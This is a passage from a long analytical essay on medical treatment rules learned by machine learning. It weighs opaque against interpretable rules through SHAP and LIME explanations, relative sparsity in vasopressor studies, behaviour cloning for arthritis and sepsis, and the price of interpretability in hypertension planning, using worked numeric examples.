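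The comparison with drugs fits treatment rules better than risk scores, because researchers can randomly assign patients to a treatment rule or to usual care and compare deaths. But researchers have only estimated the value of most learned treatment rules, including the vasopressin rule for septic shock, from past records. By London's standard, an opaque rule at that stage should be tested in a trial before doctors use it in routine care.

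Critics doubt that even a good trial record is enough. *On the justified use of AI decision support in evidence-based medicine* argues that clinicians need to know why a system produced its output, and that the output alone cannot settle what to do. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, want models designed so that practitioners can understand and question how they arrive at recommendations. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that a preference for accurate but opaque systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice", in London's phrase, because patients benefit only if they and their doctors interpret a system's output well.

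London's proposed trials would partly settle this dispute, because they would measure how patients fare when real clinicians use the rule. If a trial compared an opaque rule with a readable one, the difference in patient outcomes would reflect both the accuracy lost by using the readable rule and the misunderstandings it avoided.

### A tested rule in a new hospital

The comparison with drugs is weakest when a rule moves to another hospital. A drug's effect in a trial often carries over to other places, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from photographs. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

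Supporters of the most accurate rule reply that such failures come from the quality of the model and its training data. If developers describe the patients in that data, a doctor can compare them with the patient at hand, as careful doctors do with drug trials. Explaining a model's predictions does not make it work in a new place, and would not have improved the lighting in the Thai clinics.

The staff there could see that photographs were failing, but some failures are invisible. In the four-group example, suppose that half the patients at a second hospital never have B measured, and that its software records a missing B as "yes". In every 1,000 patients, "Treat if A or B" now selects 125 who have neither variable and whom treatment harms, so it saves 26.25 lives instead of 32.5. "Treat if A", the worse rule at the first hospital, still saves 30.

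The second hospital would struggle to discover this error by counting deaths, because it raises the death rate only from 20.5% to about 21.1%. Detecting so small a difference reliably would take more than 60,000 patients in each of the two groups compared. A doctor who read the rule and knew that a patient had never been tested for B could spot the error at once. But the hospital could also find it without understanding the rule, by noticing that the share of patients recorded as having B had jumped from 50% to 75%. Automatic checks on the inputs therefore answer part of the objection, provided someone sets them up for every variable, which means several hundred checks for a rule with several hundred inputs.

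A new trial at every hospital is not a realistic safeguard. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients. They accept that explanations cannot replace trials, but argue that developers could use both, using explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs, because hospitals let only trained specialists operate complex tools such as x-ray machines, and people need to understand and control how those tools fail.

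### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A hospital that wants both the complex rule and some understanding of it can attach an explanation to each output. Kalimouttou and colleagues used SHAP, a feature-attribution method, on their vasopressin rule. SHAP takes the difference between the prediction for one patient and the average prediction for all patients, and divides it among the model's input variables.

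In the four-group example, suppose a model exactly predicts the treatment effect in each group. The effects are +8, +4, +1 and −5 points of survival, and their average is +2. The prediction for a patient with both A and B is +8, which is 6 points above the average, and those 6 points are divided between the two variables.

Someone who knew only that the patient had A would predict the average of the two groups with A, which is +6. Learning about A therefore raises the prediction from +2 to +6, and then learning about B adds the last 2 points. In the other order, learning about B raises the prediction from +2 to +4.5, and then learning about A adds 3.5. SHAP averages each variable's contribution over the two orders.

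| Order | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | +4 | +2 |
| B first, then A | +3.5 | +2.5 |
| Average | +3.75 | +2.25 |

With more variables, the average covers every possible order. Fourteen variables have more than 87 billion orders, so programs use shortcuts.

SHAP points always add up to the right total, but doctors can easily misread them when the output is a treatment decision. A patient with B only has an effect of +1, so the rule recommends treatment, as it does for anyone whose effect is above zero. But SHAP measures the distance from the average effect of +2, and it gives this patient −3.75 points for A and +2.75 for B. The points look like advice against treatment because the number larger in size is negative.

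People may also mistake the points for causes. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated hospital patients and chose what caused kidney disease. They trained a complex model on 20,000 of these patients and tested it on 100,000 others. It had an AUC of 0.80, and its predicted risks matched the actual ones. According to SHAP, an insulin prescription had the strongest influence on the model's predictions, but insulin had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, and the researchers had left it out of the model.

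Age seemed to lower the risk of kidney disease, although the researchers had set it to raise the risk. Both old age and kidney disease put people in hospital, so among hospital patients the younger ones were more likely to have kidney disease. SHAP described the model correctly in each case. But a doctor who took the result as a description of the disease might stop a patient's insulin, which would harm the patient without helping the kidneys.

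According to *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025), clinicians may also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound model because its explanation conflicts with what they know. For example, a doctor might wrongly reject Carriero's model after seeing that age lowered the risk in it.

Carriero and colleagues stress that doctors can misinterpret readable models too. A doctor who sees insulin in a three-item risk score can just as easily mistake it for a cause. This slightly weakens the case for short rules, since seeing every variable in a rule does not tell a doctor why each one is there.

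### Criticism and defence of explanations

Babic and colleagues call what people gain from these explanations "ersatz understanding", because the reasons in an explanation may not be the ones that produced the model's output. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. After a mistake, an explanation can mislead investigators.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object mainly to explanations of decisions about individual patients. Cinà and colleagues summarise the objection: users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for one patient, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations for models in clinical use.

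Much of this criticism fits images better than patient records. Heat maps, a common kind of explanation, colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest x-rays. Cinà and colleagues add that if a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Most learned treatment rules use measurements with clear meanings, such as blood glucose and body mass index, so a doctor who sees which ones drove a prediction can judge whether that is sensible.

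*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Human experts also give reasons that differ from how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. An explanation can help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's measurements changed. Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions have given mixed results, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations made people too trusting in some of them. They suggest giving users several explanations, or making them reach their own judgement before they see the system's.

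A false but useful simplification is safe only if its user knows when it fails. Engineers know when a simplified beam formula fails, but doctors usually have no similar guide to when a SHAP chart is wrong.

Explanations in words carry a similar risk. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a case in which IBM's Watson recommended a chemotherapy drug meant only for cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The patient's cancer had not spread there, but Watson supported the recommendation with a study showing that the drug worked. A clinician could see the error easily, but might miss a subtler one with an equally respectable citation. Language models now routinely write reasons for their answers, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that this text can look like clinical reasoning while leading clinicians away from the evidence about the patient.

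### A simple rule for each patient

An explanation of a treatment rule would be more useful if doctors could apply it as a treatment rule too. In *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models*, Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen (2026) fit a separate simple rule for each patient. They improve on LIME, an older technique that changes a patient's variables at random, records how the complex model's predictions change and fits a simple formula to the results. Because LIME changes each variable separately, it can produce impossible patients, such as someone with severe kidney failure but normal creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when kidneys fail.

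The new method has four steps:

1. The researchers train a complex model, such as a neural network, to predict each patient's outcome from the patient's variables and the treatment.
2. They generate simulated patients who resemble the real one. A second network compresses the variables into a few numbers that capture how they vary together. The researchers add small random changes to these numbers and convert them back into full sets of variables, then give each simulated patient one of the two treatments at random.
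3. The complex model predicts an outcome for every simulated patient.
4. The researchers fit several simple formulas to these predictions. A further network assigns each simulated patient to one formula, and the real patient gets the formula that this network selects for them.

Each formula has the form

$$\text{predicted outcome} = \text{baseline} + T\,(c_0 + c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots)$$

Here T is 1 for the first treatment and 0 for the second, the x's are the patient's variables and the c's are the weights for that patient. The part in brackets is the estimated effect of choosing the first treatment over the second, so its sign determines the recommendation. The baseline does not affect the choice, so it need not be readable.

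Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with four variables. Two of them changed the effect of treatment, with different weights in each of four regions. The new method chose the right treatment for more than 99% of 1,000 test patients, about the same as the complex model. LIME was right for about 88%, and a causal forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, for 97% to 99%. When the researchers made the true effect curved, so that the simple formulas no longer matched its shape, the new method was still right for more than 98%.

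These results show that the method can recover a pattern that is simple within each region. The researchers built that pattern into the simulated data, and real patients may not follow it. For the simulation, they report the share of correct decisions but not the value of the rules.

They then applied the method to 1,819 women with breast cancer who had started hormone treatment. About a quarter took tamoxifen and the rest took an aromatase inhibitor, another type of hormone drug. The outcome was the change within about three months in AST, a liver enzyme that rises when the liver is damaged. A neural network explained 91% of the variation in this change among the women held back for testing, compared with 78% for a simple linear formula. Much of that accuracy probably comes from the AST level before treatment, which the researchers subtracted to calculate the change. The largest fall was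 731 units, which was possible only for someone who started near the highest recorded level of 750. Predicting such a fall is little help in deciding which drug is better.

The researchers estimated the value of several rules by reweighting the records of 454 test patients. A lower value means a larger average fall in the enzyme.

| Rule | Women given an aromatase inhibitor | Estimated change in AST |
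|---|---|---|
| Separate simple rule for each patient | 28 | −2.922 |
| Complex model | 30 | −2.800 |
| Tamoxifen for everyone (causal forest) | 0 | −2.733 |
| LIME | 30 | −2.413 |

The new method's advantage over giving everyone tamoxifen is 0.189 units. The researchers give no margin of error, and the estimate rests mainly on the roughly 110 test patients who actually took tamoxifen, each with a weight of about four. If the enzyme rose by 21 units in one woman on tamoxifen, and the new method would have given her the other drug, she alone would account for almost the whole difference. The evidence does not show that choosing a drug for each woman is better than giving them all tamoxifen. The score also ignores whether the cancer returns, and preventing that is the main reason for giving either drug.

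The local rules also do not always agree with the complex model. The new method recommended an aromatase inhibitor for 28 women and the complex model recommended one for 30, so they disagreed about at least two. The new method's predictions differed from the complex model's by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.54 for LIME. Despite this closer match, a doctor treating one of the women they disagreed about would read reasons for one drug while the complex model recommended the other.

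Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues reply that doctors can use a standard measure of fit to check how closely the local formula matches the complex model. The match should be close if the simulated patients are similar enough to the real one and the complex model is nearly linear among them. For two women they examined closely, the local formula explained 96% and 97% of the variation in the complex model's predictions. They had to leave out one test patient because her values were so extreme that the simulated patients fell outside the data. Doctors may most want advice for patients like her.

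A hospital could avoid the disagreement by letting the local formulas make the recommendations. Each patient would then have a rule that matched the decision exactly, and researchers could test the formulas in a trial like any other rule. But nobody could review all the formulas in advance. Creatinine counted in favour of one drug for one of the two women and against it for the other. Race and marital status had larger weights for the second woman. A doctor could question these weights only after the system had produced them for the patient.

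## The case for changing current practice in only a few places

Weisenthal and colleagues argue that doctors considering a new treatment rule most need to understand how it differs from the way they already decide. The rule can use many variables, as long as it departs from current practice in only a few respects. Weisenthal's group calls this relative sparsity.

Clinicians find it hard to abandon established habits, and they have to justify changes to their patients, which is easier with one change than with nine. Researchers can also test a rule on past records more reliably when it is close to current practice than when it differs a lot, because the effective sample is larger.

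### Penalising the difference

The method has two steps. First, the researchers fit a logistic regression to the records to estimate how clinicians decide:

$$P(\text{treat} \mid x) = \frac{e^{b_1x_1 + \dots + b_Kx_K}}{1 + e^{b_1x_1 + \dots + b_Kx_K}}$$

The x's are the patient's variables, each divided by its standard deviation so that the coefficients are comparable. A positive b means clinicians treat more readily as its variable rises.

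The new rule has the same form but its own coefficients, written β. In the second step, the researchers choose the β's that maximise

$$\hat V(\beta) - \lambda \sum_{k} |\beta_k - b_k|$$

The first term estimates the rule's value by reweighting past patients. The second is a penalty of λ for each unit a coefficient moves away from current practice.

Suppose the outcome is blood pressure and λ is 1, so changing any coefficient by 0.1 carries a penalty of 0.1 points of pressure. If changing the lactate coefficient by 0.1 would raise patients' average pressure by only 0.05 points, the gain is smaller than the penalty, and the coefficient stays at its value in current practice. If the same change to another coefficient would raise average pressure by 0.4 points, that coefficient moves until a further step would gain less than the penalty.

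An ordinary lasso penalizes each coefficient's distance from zero instead. *Inference for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2023), a follow-up paper, estimates current practice in intensive care. Doctors were more likely to give a drug that raises blood pressure when lactate was high (coefficient 0.426), when the patient was less conscious (−0.585 on a scale where higher means more alert) and when urine output was low (−0.300). A lasso penalty strong enough to leave one variable would set all three coefficients to zero, so doctors who followed the resulting short rule would have to stop responding to lactate, consciousness and urine output. With relative sparsity, they could carry on as before with all three. At a very large λ, the lasso gives every patient the same chance of treatment, while relative sparsity reproduces current practice.

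The researchers choose the largest λ at which the new rule's estimated value is at least one standard error above that of current practice. This picks the smallest departure from current practice that promises a noticeable gain. The follow-up warns against using this threshold everywhere, because the standard error shrinks as the number of patients grows, and with four times as many patients the required gain is half as large. It suggests a fixed percentage improvement as one alternative.

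### The vasopressor study

Weisenthal and colleagues tried the method on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure and can have serious side effects. Doctors differ in when they give them. The data covered 4,715 patients with low blood pressure and came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The model of current practice used nine variables: mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat), heart rate, urine output, lactate, consciousness, creatinine, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, bilirubin and platelet count.

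The penalty left eight of the nine coefficients at their current values and changed only the one for mean arterial pressure. The estimated average pressure rose from 57.46 under current practice to 59.89 under the new rule, still just below 60, the level that the follow-up uses to define low blood pressure.

The researchers doubted the result because the coefficient for blood pressure had moved in a clinically odd direction. The follow-up paper repeats the analysis with two decisions, 15 minutes apart. Under current practice the coefficient was −0.070, so doctors were slightly more likely to give a vasopressor when pressure was lower. Under the new rule it was 0.132. For a patient whose pressure is one standard deviation higher, the odds of treatment are 7% lower under current practice and 14% higher under the new rule. The new rule would therefore give a drug meant to raise blood pressure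 more often to patients whose pressure was less low.

They suspected that patients differed in ways the records did not capture. Suppose the drug raises everyone's pressure by 3 points, but among patients with the lowest pressure, doctors give it mainly to those who are deteriorating, which the records do not show. The treated patients would have fallen to 52 without the drug and reach 55 with it, while the untreated patients, who were more stable, are at 57. The drug then appears to lower pressure by 2 points. Among patients with higher pressure, doctors' choices depend less on unrecorded signs, so the true 3-point benefit appears in the data. A rule learned from these records will shift treatment towards patients with higher pressure, who need it less.

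The goal may also have been too simple. It counts a rise from 58 to 61 the same as a rise from 45 to 48, although a patient at 45 is in more danger, and it ignores deaths and side effects. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest adding death and serious illness to the goal.

A doctor reviewing the rule would see the odd coefficient at once because only one changed, whereas it would have been easier to miss if all nine had. Noticing the problem does not correct it, however. Researchers could require the rule to treat more readily as pressure falls, making it monotone, but the records would be as misleading as before.

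### How certain the one change is

The first paper gave no margin of error for the changed coefficient. The best unrestricted rule gives each patient a treatment probability of exactly 0 or 1, which a logistic formula can reach only with infinite coefficients, so there is no finite value to put a confidence interval around.

The follow-up therefore adds a second penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how far the new rule's treatment probabilities are from those of current practice. If doctors treat half of some group and the new rule would treat a quarter, the divergence for that group is

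$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.25} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.75} \approx 0.14$$

It is about 1.6 if the new rule would treat only 1% of them, and it grows without limit as the rule approaches certainty, which keeps the coefficients finite.

The researchers also make the first penalty adaptive. They estimate the rule once without the penalty, then apply a smaller penalty to coefficients that changed a lot and a larger one to those that barely changed. They also split the patients in half, using one half to choose which coefficients may change and the other to estimate the new values and their intervals. If they used the same patients for both steps, a coefficient that looked promising by chance would also look significant.

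In 500 simulated datasets, the 95% intervals contained the target coefficient 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the weight of the second penalty. The target is the best coefficient under that penalty, so it also depends heavily on the weight. Current practice had a coefficient of 0.2 in the simulation, while the target was −6.33 with a very light penalty, −0.13 with a moderate one and 0.03 with a heavier one. The intervals therefore describe uncertainty about a compromise the researchers chose, and they don't show whether a larger change from current practice would help patients more.

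The second half of the vasopressor data contained 2,352 patients. The interval for the new blood pressure coefficient ran from −0.136 to 0.400, which includes both zero and the current value of −0.070. This was the only change the method recommended, and the best coefficient could easily be the current one. On this evidence, doctors have no reason to change how they respond to blood pressure.

A short description of how the rule differs from current practice also has limited benefit for a doctor. The complete rule still requires all nine variables and a computer, and it returns a probability of treatment. Current practice here is an average over many doctors, so a doctor whose own practice is far from that average might have to change much more than one habit to adopt the rule.

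### Few changed coefficients or few changed decisions

A change in one coefficient can alter the treatment of every patient. In the four-group example, suppose clinicians follow the 25% risk threshold and so treat everyone without A. A formula for this practice needs only a negative coefficient for A. If researchers make that coefficient positive, clinicians treat everyone with A instead, and the treatment decision is reversed for all 1,000 patients. The penalty discourages so large a change, but a doctor who heard that only one coefficient had changed would probably not expect every decision to be reversed.

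In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) limit how many decisions change. They penalize each departure from the current rule and look for the best rule whose expected total penalty stays within a set limit. They describe the result as a list of exceptions to the current rule. In their example, a fitness app tells a user who mostly does cardio to follow it with weightlifting instead of stretching, and to expect more fat loss.

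With the same starting practice in the four-group example, each change applies to one group:

| Groups whose treatment changes | Change added | Lives saved compared with treating nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −10 |
| 1 | Treat patients with A and B | 10 |
| 2 | Stop treating patients with neither | 22.5 |
| 3 | Treat patients with A only | 32.5 |

The first change saves 20 lives, the second 12.5 and the third 10. A hospital that could persuade its doctors to accept only the first would get almost half of the possible improvement of 42.5 lives, and the instruction would fit in a sentence.

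When there are thousands of kinds of patient, a list of exceptions becomes too long to read. Yao and colleagues group similar exceptions with a simple rule-based classifier and leave out differences that would lead to the same next state. They demonstrated this method on a small artificial problem and a two-dimensional navigation task, so its usefulness for treatment rules is untested.

### Recommending what most clinicians do

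Anton Matsson and a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden build the new rule directly from a readable model of current practice. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026) fit a decision tree that predicts which treatment clinicians chose. Each branch ends in a group of patients whom clinicians treated similarly, and the simplest version of the rule gives every patient the most common treatment in their group. Imitating recorded decisions in this way is called behaviour cloning.

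If the tree captures every medical reason for choosing a treatment, the remaining differences within a group come from doctors' habits. Giving everyone in the group its most common treatment removes those differences. The rule can instead allow the k most common treatments, keeping their relative proportions. If doctors gave one drug to 60% of a group, a second to 25% and others to the rest, a rule with k = 2 would give the first drug to 71% and the second to 29%. A third version picks whichever of the k most common treatments had the best average outcome in the group.

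The group tested these rules on two sets of patients. The first was 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis from an American registry, followed for at least two years after starting a biologic or similar targeted drug. Their doctors chose among eight classes of treatment. The outcome was a disease activity score, with anything above 10 meaning moderate or high activity. The second was 11,482 intensive-care patients with sepsis, also from MIMIC-III. Every four hours, for up to a day, their doctors chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the outcome was survival.

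People with arthritis usually stay on the same drug from one visit to the next. A single decision tree that predicts their treatment therefore splits first on the previous drug and then repeats the same questions in each branch. Matsson and colleagues replaced it with three trees, one for the first choice of drug, one for whether to switch and one for which drug to switch to. These predicted doctors' choices with an average AUC of 0.949, against 0.920 for the single tree and 0.918 for a neural network that read the whole history. In sepsis the neural network did slightly better, at 0.881 against 0.868. Readers can compare the trees with clinical guidelines. For example, most patients started with a TNF inhibitor, a drug that blocks an inflammatory protein, as the guidelines recommend.

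In arthritis, the estimated average disease activity was 11.1 under current practice and 9.3 if every patient received the most common treatment. Across 50 random divisions of the patients, the middle half of the results for one rule did not overlap with the middle half for the other. The effective sample was 406 patients, far more than in most tests of learned rules. The advantage shrank as more treatments were allowed, with estimated disease activity rising to 10.0 for two treatments and 10.5 for three. With all eight allowed, the rule is the same as current practice.

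In sepsis, choosing the most common of 25 treatment combinations at every step gave an estimated survival of 87%, compared with 86% under current practice. Few patients had been treated this way throughout, so the estimates varied too much between divisions of the data to establish a gain. Allowing the three most common combinations raised the effective sample size from 64 to 629 and gave a steadier estimate of just under 88%.

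Some of these gains may not be real. A large group of arthritis patients had a less than 7% chance of switching drugs, so under the rule they stay on their current drug. But patients usually stay on a drug because it works. The model adjusts for recorded disease activity, but if doctors switched some patients because of pain or side effects missing from the records, the patients whose treatment matched the rule would have done better anyway. Similarly, sepsis patients who received unusual doses may have been unusually ill. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could bias their estimates, particularly for the version that picks treatments by their past outcomes.

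In the thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025), from the same group, reports that readable models of doctors' choices performed about as well as opaque ones across four clinical decision problems when they used recent measurements and a few simple summaries of a patient's history. Matsson also proposes choosing a small set of real patients whose cases typify how doctors decide, then showing what a new rule would do for each. A doctor could review a dozen such cases without reading a formula.

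### What staying close may cost

A rule that copies what most doctors do cannot recommend a treatment they seldom give, even if it is the best one. If the clinicians in the four-group example treat only 2 of the 250 patients with both variables, the rule would recommend no treatment for that group and save none of the 20 lives that treatment could save.

At first sight, the sepsis results support this objection, because the estimated survival rises as rules move away from current practice:

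| Rule for sepsis patients | Estimated survival | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 86% | 2,297 |
| Most common choice | 87% | 64 |
| Best past outcome among the three most common | 93% | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning, a neural-network method | 95% | 2 |
| Treatment chosen at random | 99% | 2 |

But doctors could not plausibly save 99% of sepsis patients by choosing doses at random. The estimate has an effective sample size of two, so it reflects the outcomes of a couple of patients who happened to receive the doses that the rule picked. The 93% and 95% estimates are little more reliable, so they don't show how much a rule that departs far from current practice could improve survival.

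Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined how much past records can show about such rules, using ICU-Sepsis, a simulated ward that other researchers had built from MIMIC-III. It sorts patients into 713 states and offers 25 treatments in each. Of the 17,825 combinations, only 2,238 occurred more than 20 times in the records. The simulation uses made-up outcomes for the rest, and by default it gives each rarely recorded treatment the average effect of the well-recorded ones for the same state.

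Alif and colleagues replaced this assumption with a worst case, in which every rarely given treatment is fatal, and a best case, in which every such treatment leads to survival.

| Rule | Survival if rare treatments are fatal | Survival if they work like the usual ones | Survival in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule using only well-recorded treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
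| Random choice | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

The first row is the same in every column because that rule never uses a rare treatment. Under the default assumption it beats the clinicians by 9 points, so a rule limited to treatments doctors already give can still do much better than they do. This restriction is much looser than following the majority or changing one coefficient, since it allows any treatment with more than 20 recorded uses in a state. The 9-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers scored the rule on the same simulation they used to find it.

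Even this advantage depends on an assumption about rare treatments. The clinicians' rule has a 48% chance of using at least one of them on a patient, and if they are as good as they could possibly be, it reaches 89.2% and does better. Alif and colleagues also compared rules learned by 20 methods. The records showed which rule was better in only 6.6% of pairs where at least one rule used rare treatments. That share rises to 46.3% if rare treatments have no hidden benefit, but about half of the comparisons that need this assumption no longer hold if the hidden benefit is 9% of the largest possible.

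The simulation cannot measure how much patients might lose when a rule avoids rare treatments. Under both its default assumption and the alternative that rare treatments are fatal, a rare treatment is never better than the best well-recorded one. No rule can therefore score higher than the best rule that avoids rare treatments, regardless of how those treatments would affect real patients.

Staying close to current practice can do a lot of harm where most doctors share a mistake, as surgeons did over radical mastectomy. Their records would have contained few smaller operations to compare it with, and a rule that followed the majority would have recommended it.

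Most of this evidence also comes from one hospital's records, since the vasopressor study, the Swedish group's sepsis analysis and ICU-Sepsis all use MIMIC-III. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, finds the same reliance on one or two databases across acute care research. It argues that studies of past records are an early step that can identify promising changes and rule out poorly supported ones, and that researchers should not describe a high estimated value as a clinical improvement. A small change from current practice is a good candidate for a trial because doctors are more likely to regard both arms as acceptable care. A treatment that doctors rarely give needs a trial even more, because past records contain little about it.

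## How much health benefit a restricted treatment rule gives up

A restriction on a treatment rule, whether on its variables, its shape or its distance from current practice, can leave patients worse off. Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, define the price of interpretability as the value of the best possible rule minus the value of the best rule that obeys the restriction:

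$$\text{price}(C) = V(d^*) - \max_{d \in C} V(d)$$

Here d* is the best rule of any kind, and C is the set of rules that the restriction allows. In the four-group example, the best rule saves 32.5 lives per 1,000 patients and the best rule with one variable saves 30, a loss of 2.5. The loss from allowing no variables, which means treating everyone alike, is 12.5.

The price cannot be negative, because no rule beats the best one. But hospitals never have the best rule of any kind. They have rules that researchers learned from limited data, and a learned rule falls short of the best rule of its kind. The shortfall is usually smaller for a restricted rule, because there is less to estimate. When researchers compare two learned rules, what patients lose from the restriction is

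$$\text{loss} = \text{price} + \text{shortfall of the restricted rule} - \text{shortfall of the unrestricted rule}$$

If the last term is large enough, the loss is negative and patients do better under the restricted rule.

Suppose the hospital in the four-group example also records two yes/no variables that have nothing to do with the treatment. Researchers run a trial that treats a random half of the patients, and they learn two rules from it. The long rule uses all four variables, which divide the patients into 16 groups, and treats every group in which the treated patients survived more often. The short rule does the same with only two groups, patients with A and patients without. Over many such trials, the rules would save roughly these numbers of lives per 1,000 later patients:

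| Patients in the trial | Long rule (16 groups) | Short rule (A only) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.1 | 26.5 |
| 10,000 | 29.6 | 29.3 |
| 100,000 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

With data from 1,000 patients, the short rule saves 3.5 fewer lives than the best short rule, and the long rule saves 10.4 fewer than the best long rule. The best long rule saves 2.5 more lives than the best short rule, so the short rule's net loss is 2.5 + 3.5 − 10.4 = −4.4 lives, which means it saves 4.4 more lives than the long rule. With data from 100,000 patients, both shortfalls nearly vanish and most of the 2.5-life loss remains.

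### Blood pressure treatment that never gets weaker

Garcia and colleagues calculated how much health benefit is lost when treatment with blood pressure drugs may never become weaker as a patient's health worsens. This restriction does not reduce the number of variables. Every plan they studied uses the patient's age, sex, race, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol, and a computer works out a separate plan for each person. They state that by "interpretable" they do not mean transparent.

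The model covers ten years of a patient's life as a Markov decision process, a series of yearly steps in which the patient's current state and treatment determine the probabilities of next year's state. A patient can be healthy, have a history of heart attack, stroke or both, or be dead. Each year the doctor chooses among 196 combinations of up to five drugs. The model adds up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less, and subtracts a small amount for the burden of each drug.

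The patients were 4,590 participants in a national US health survey, aged 40 to 60, who had never had a heart attack or stroke. They represent 66.5 million adults. For each of them, Garcia and colleagues found the best unrestricted plan and the best plan under two versions of the restriction. The strict version ranks every drug combination by how much it should reduce risk and requires

$$\pi(s) \le \pi(s') \quad \text{whenever } s \le s'$$

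where s and s′ are states of health in order of severity and π(s) is the rank of the treatment in state s. The looser version requires only that the number of drugs never falls as the patient moves into a worse category, so a doctor may replace one drug with a weaker one. The comparison was with the 2017 US guidelines. The results are per 100,000 people:

| Rule | QALYs gained over the guidelines | Heart attacks and strokes prevented | Price in QALYs |
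|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3,262.01 | 305.98 | none |
| Number of drugs never falls | 3,246.62 | 305.10 | 15.38 |
| Strength never falls | 3,246.46 | 305.09 | 15.55 |

A loss of about 15 QALYs per 100,000 people is roughly 80 minutes of healthy life per person, while the gain over the guidelines is about 12 days per person. Over the whole population, the loss adds up to some 10,000 QALYs. Nearly a third of the gain over the guidelines comes from people whose blood pressure is just above normal, whom the guidelines leave untreated. That part of the gain depends on treating more people, which a much simpler rule could also do.

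### Why the unrestricted rule looked odd

Garcia and colleagues examined the treatment plans for a 45-year-old non-smoker with mildly high blood pressure. Under the unrestricted rule, this patient takes one drug while healthy and stops after a heart attack or stroke, the opposite of what most doctors would expect.

The oddity comes from how the model counts benefit. Before a heart attack or stroke, the drug helps keep the patient in the healthy state, which is worth many QALYs. Afterwards the patient has less to lose, and in the model the drug's remaining benefit is smaller than the burden of taking it. With a different goal, such as preventing as many heart attacks and strokes as possible, the best rule might prescribe the highest permitted dose, which doctors might find just as strange.

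Both restricted rules keep the patient on the drug and lose less than 0.0001 QALYs, or under an hour of healthy life. For a patient with more severe high blood pressure, the unrestricted rule switches from a beta-blocker to a slightly weaker drug, an ACE inhibitor, after a stroke. The looser restriction allows this switch because the patient still takes one drug, but the strict one keeps the patient on the beta-blocker.

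### Why the price rose under other assumptions

Restricting the treatment rule gives up little health benefit, partly because everyone in the main analysis starts out healthy. The rules differ mostly in how they treat people who have had a heart attack or stroke, and few people have one within ten years.

Suppose a drug adds four days to the life of a healthy person and takes two days from the life of someone who has had a heart attack. The best rule is to treat only the healthy, but the restriction forbids that, so a doctor must treat everyone, only the sicker patients, or nobody.

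| Healthy people in every 100 | Days gained under the best rule | Days gained under the best restricted rule | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 380 | 370 (treat everyone) | 10 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 (treat everyone) | 100 |
| 25 | 100 | 0 (treat nobody) | 100 |

The best unrestricted rule is the same in every row, but the best restricted rule changes with the mix of patients. Garcia and colleagues prove this in general for rules that never weaken. Researchers therefore need to know who will be treated with such a rule before choosing it, because a rule that suits a general practice may be a poor choice for a stroke clinic.

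In the hypertension model, giving equal weight to every starting state raised the loss to 121 QALYs per 100,000 people under the looser restriction and 129 under the strict one, which is still only about 11 hours of healthy life per person.

The health benefit given up also depends on how treatments are ranked by strength. When Garcia and colleagues ranked the drugs by their effect on diastolic pressure, the lower number in a blood pressure reading, the loss under the strict rule rose from 18 to 71. The model's risk formula uses only the upper number, so the strict rule had to step up through drugs that were "stronger" in a way that did not reduce the modelled risk. Under the looser restriction, the loss rose only from 18 to 20.

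These extra analyses left out 13 million of the 66.5 million people because the computer could not solve at least one version of their problem within an hour. That exclusion alone raised the health benefit given up in the original setting from about 15 to 18.

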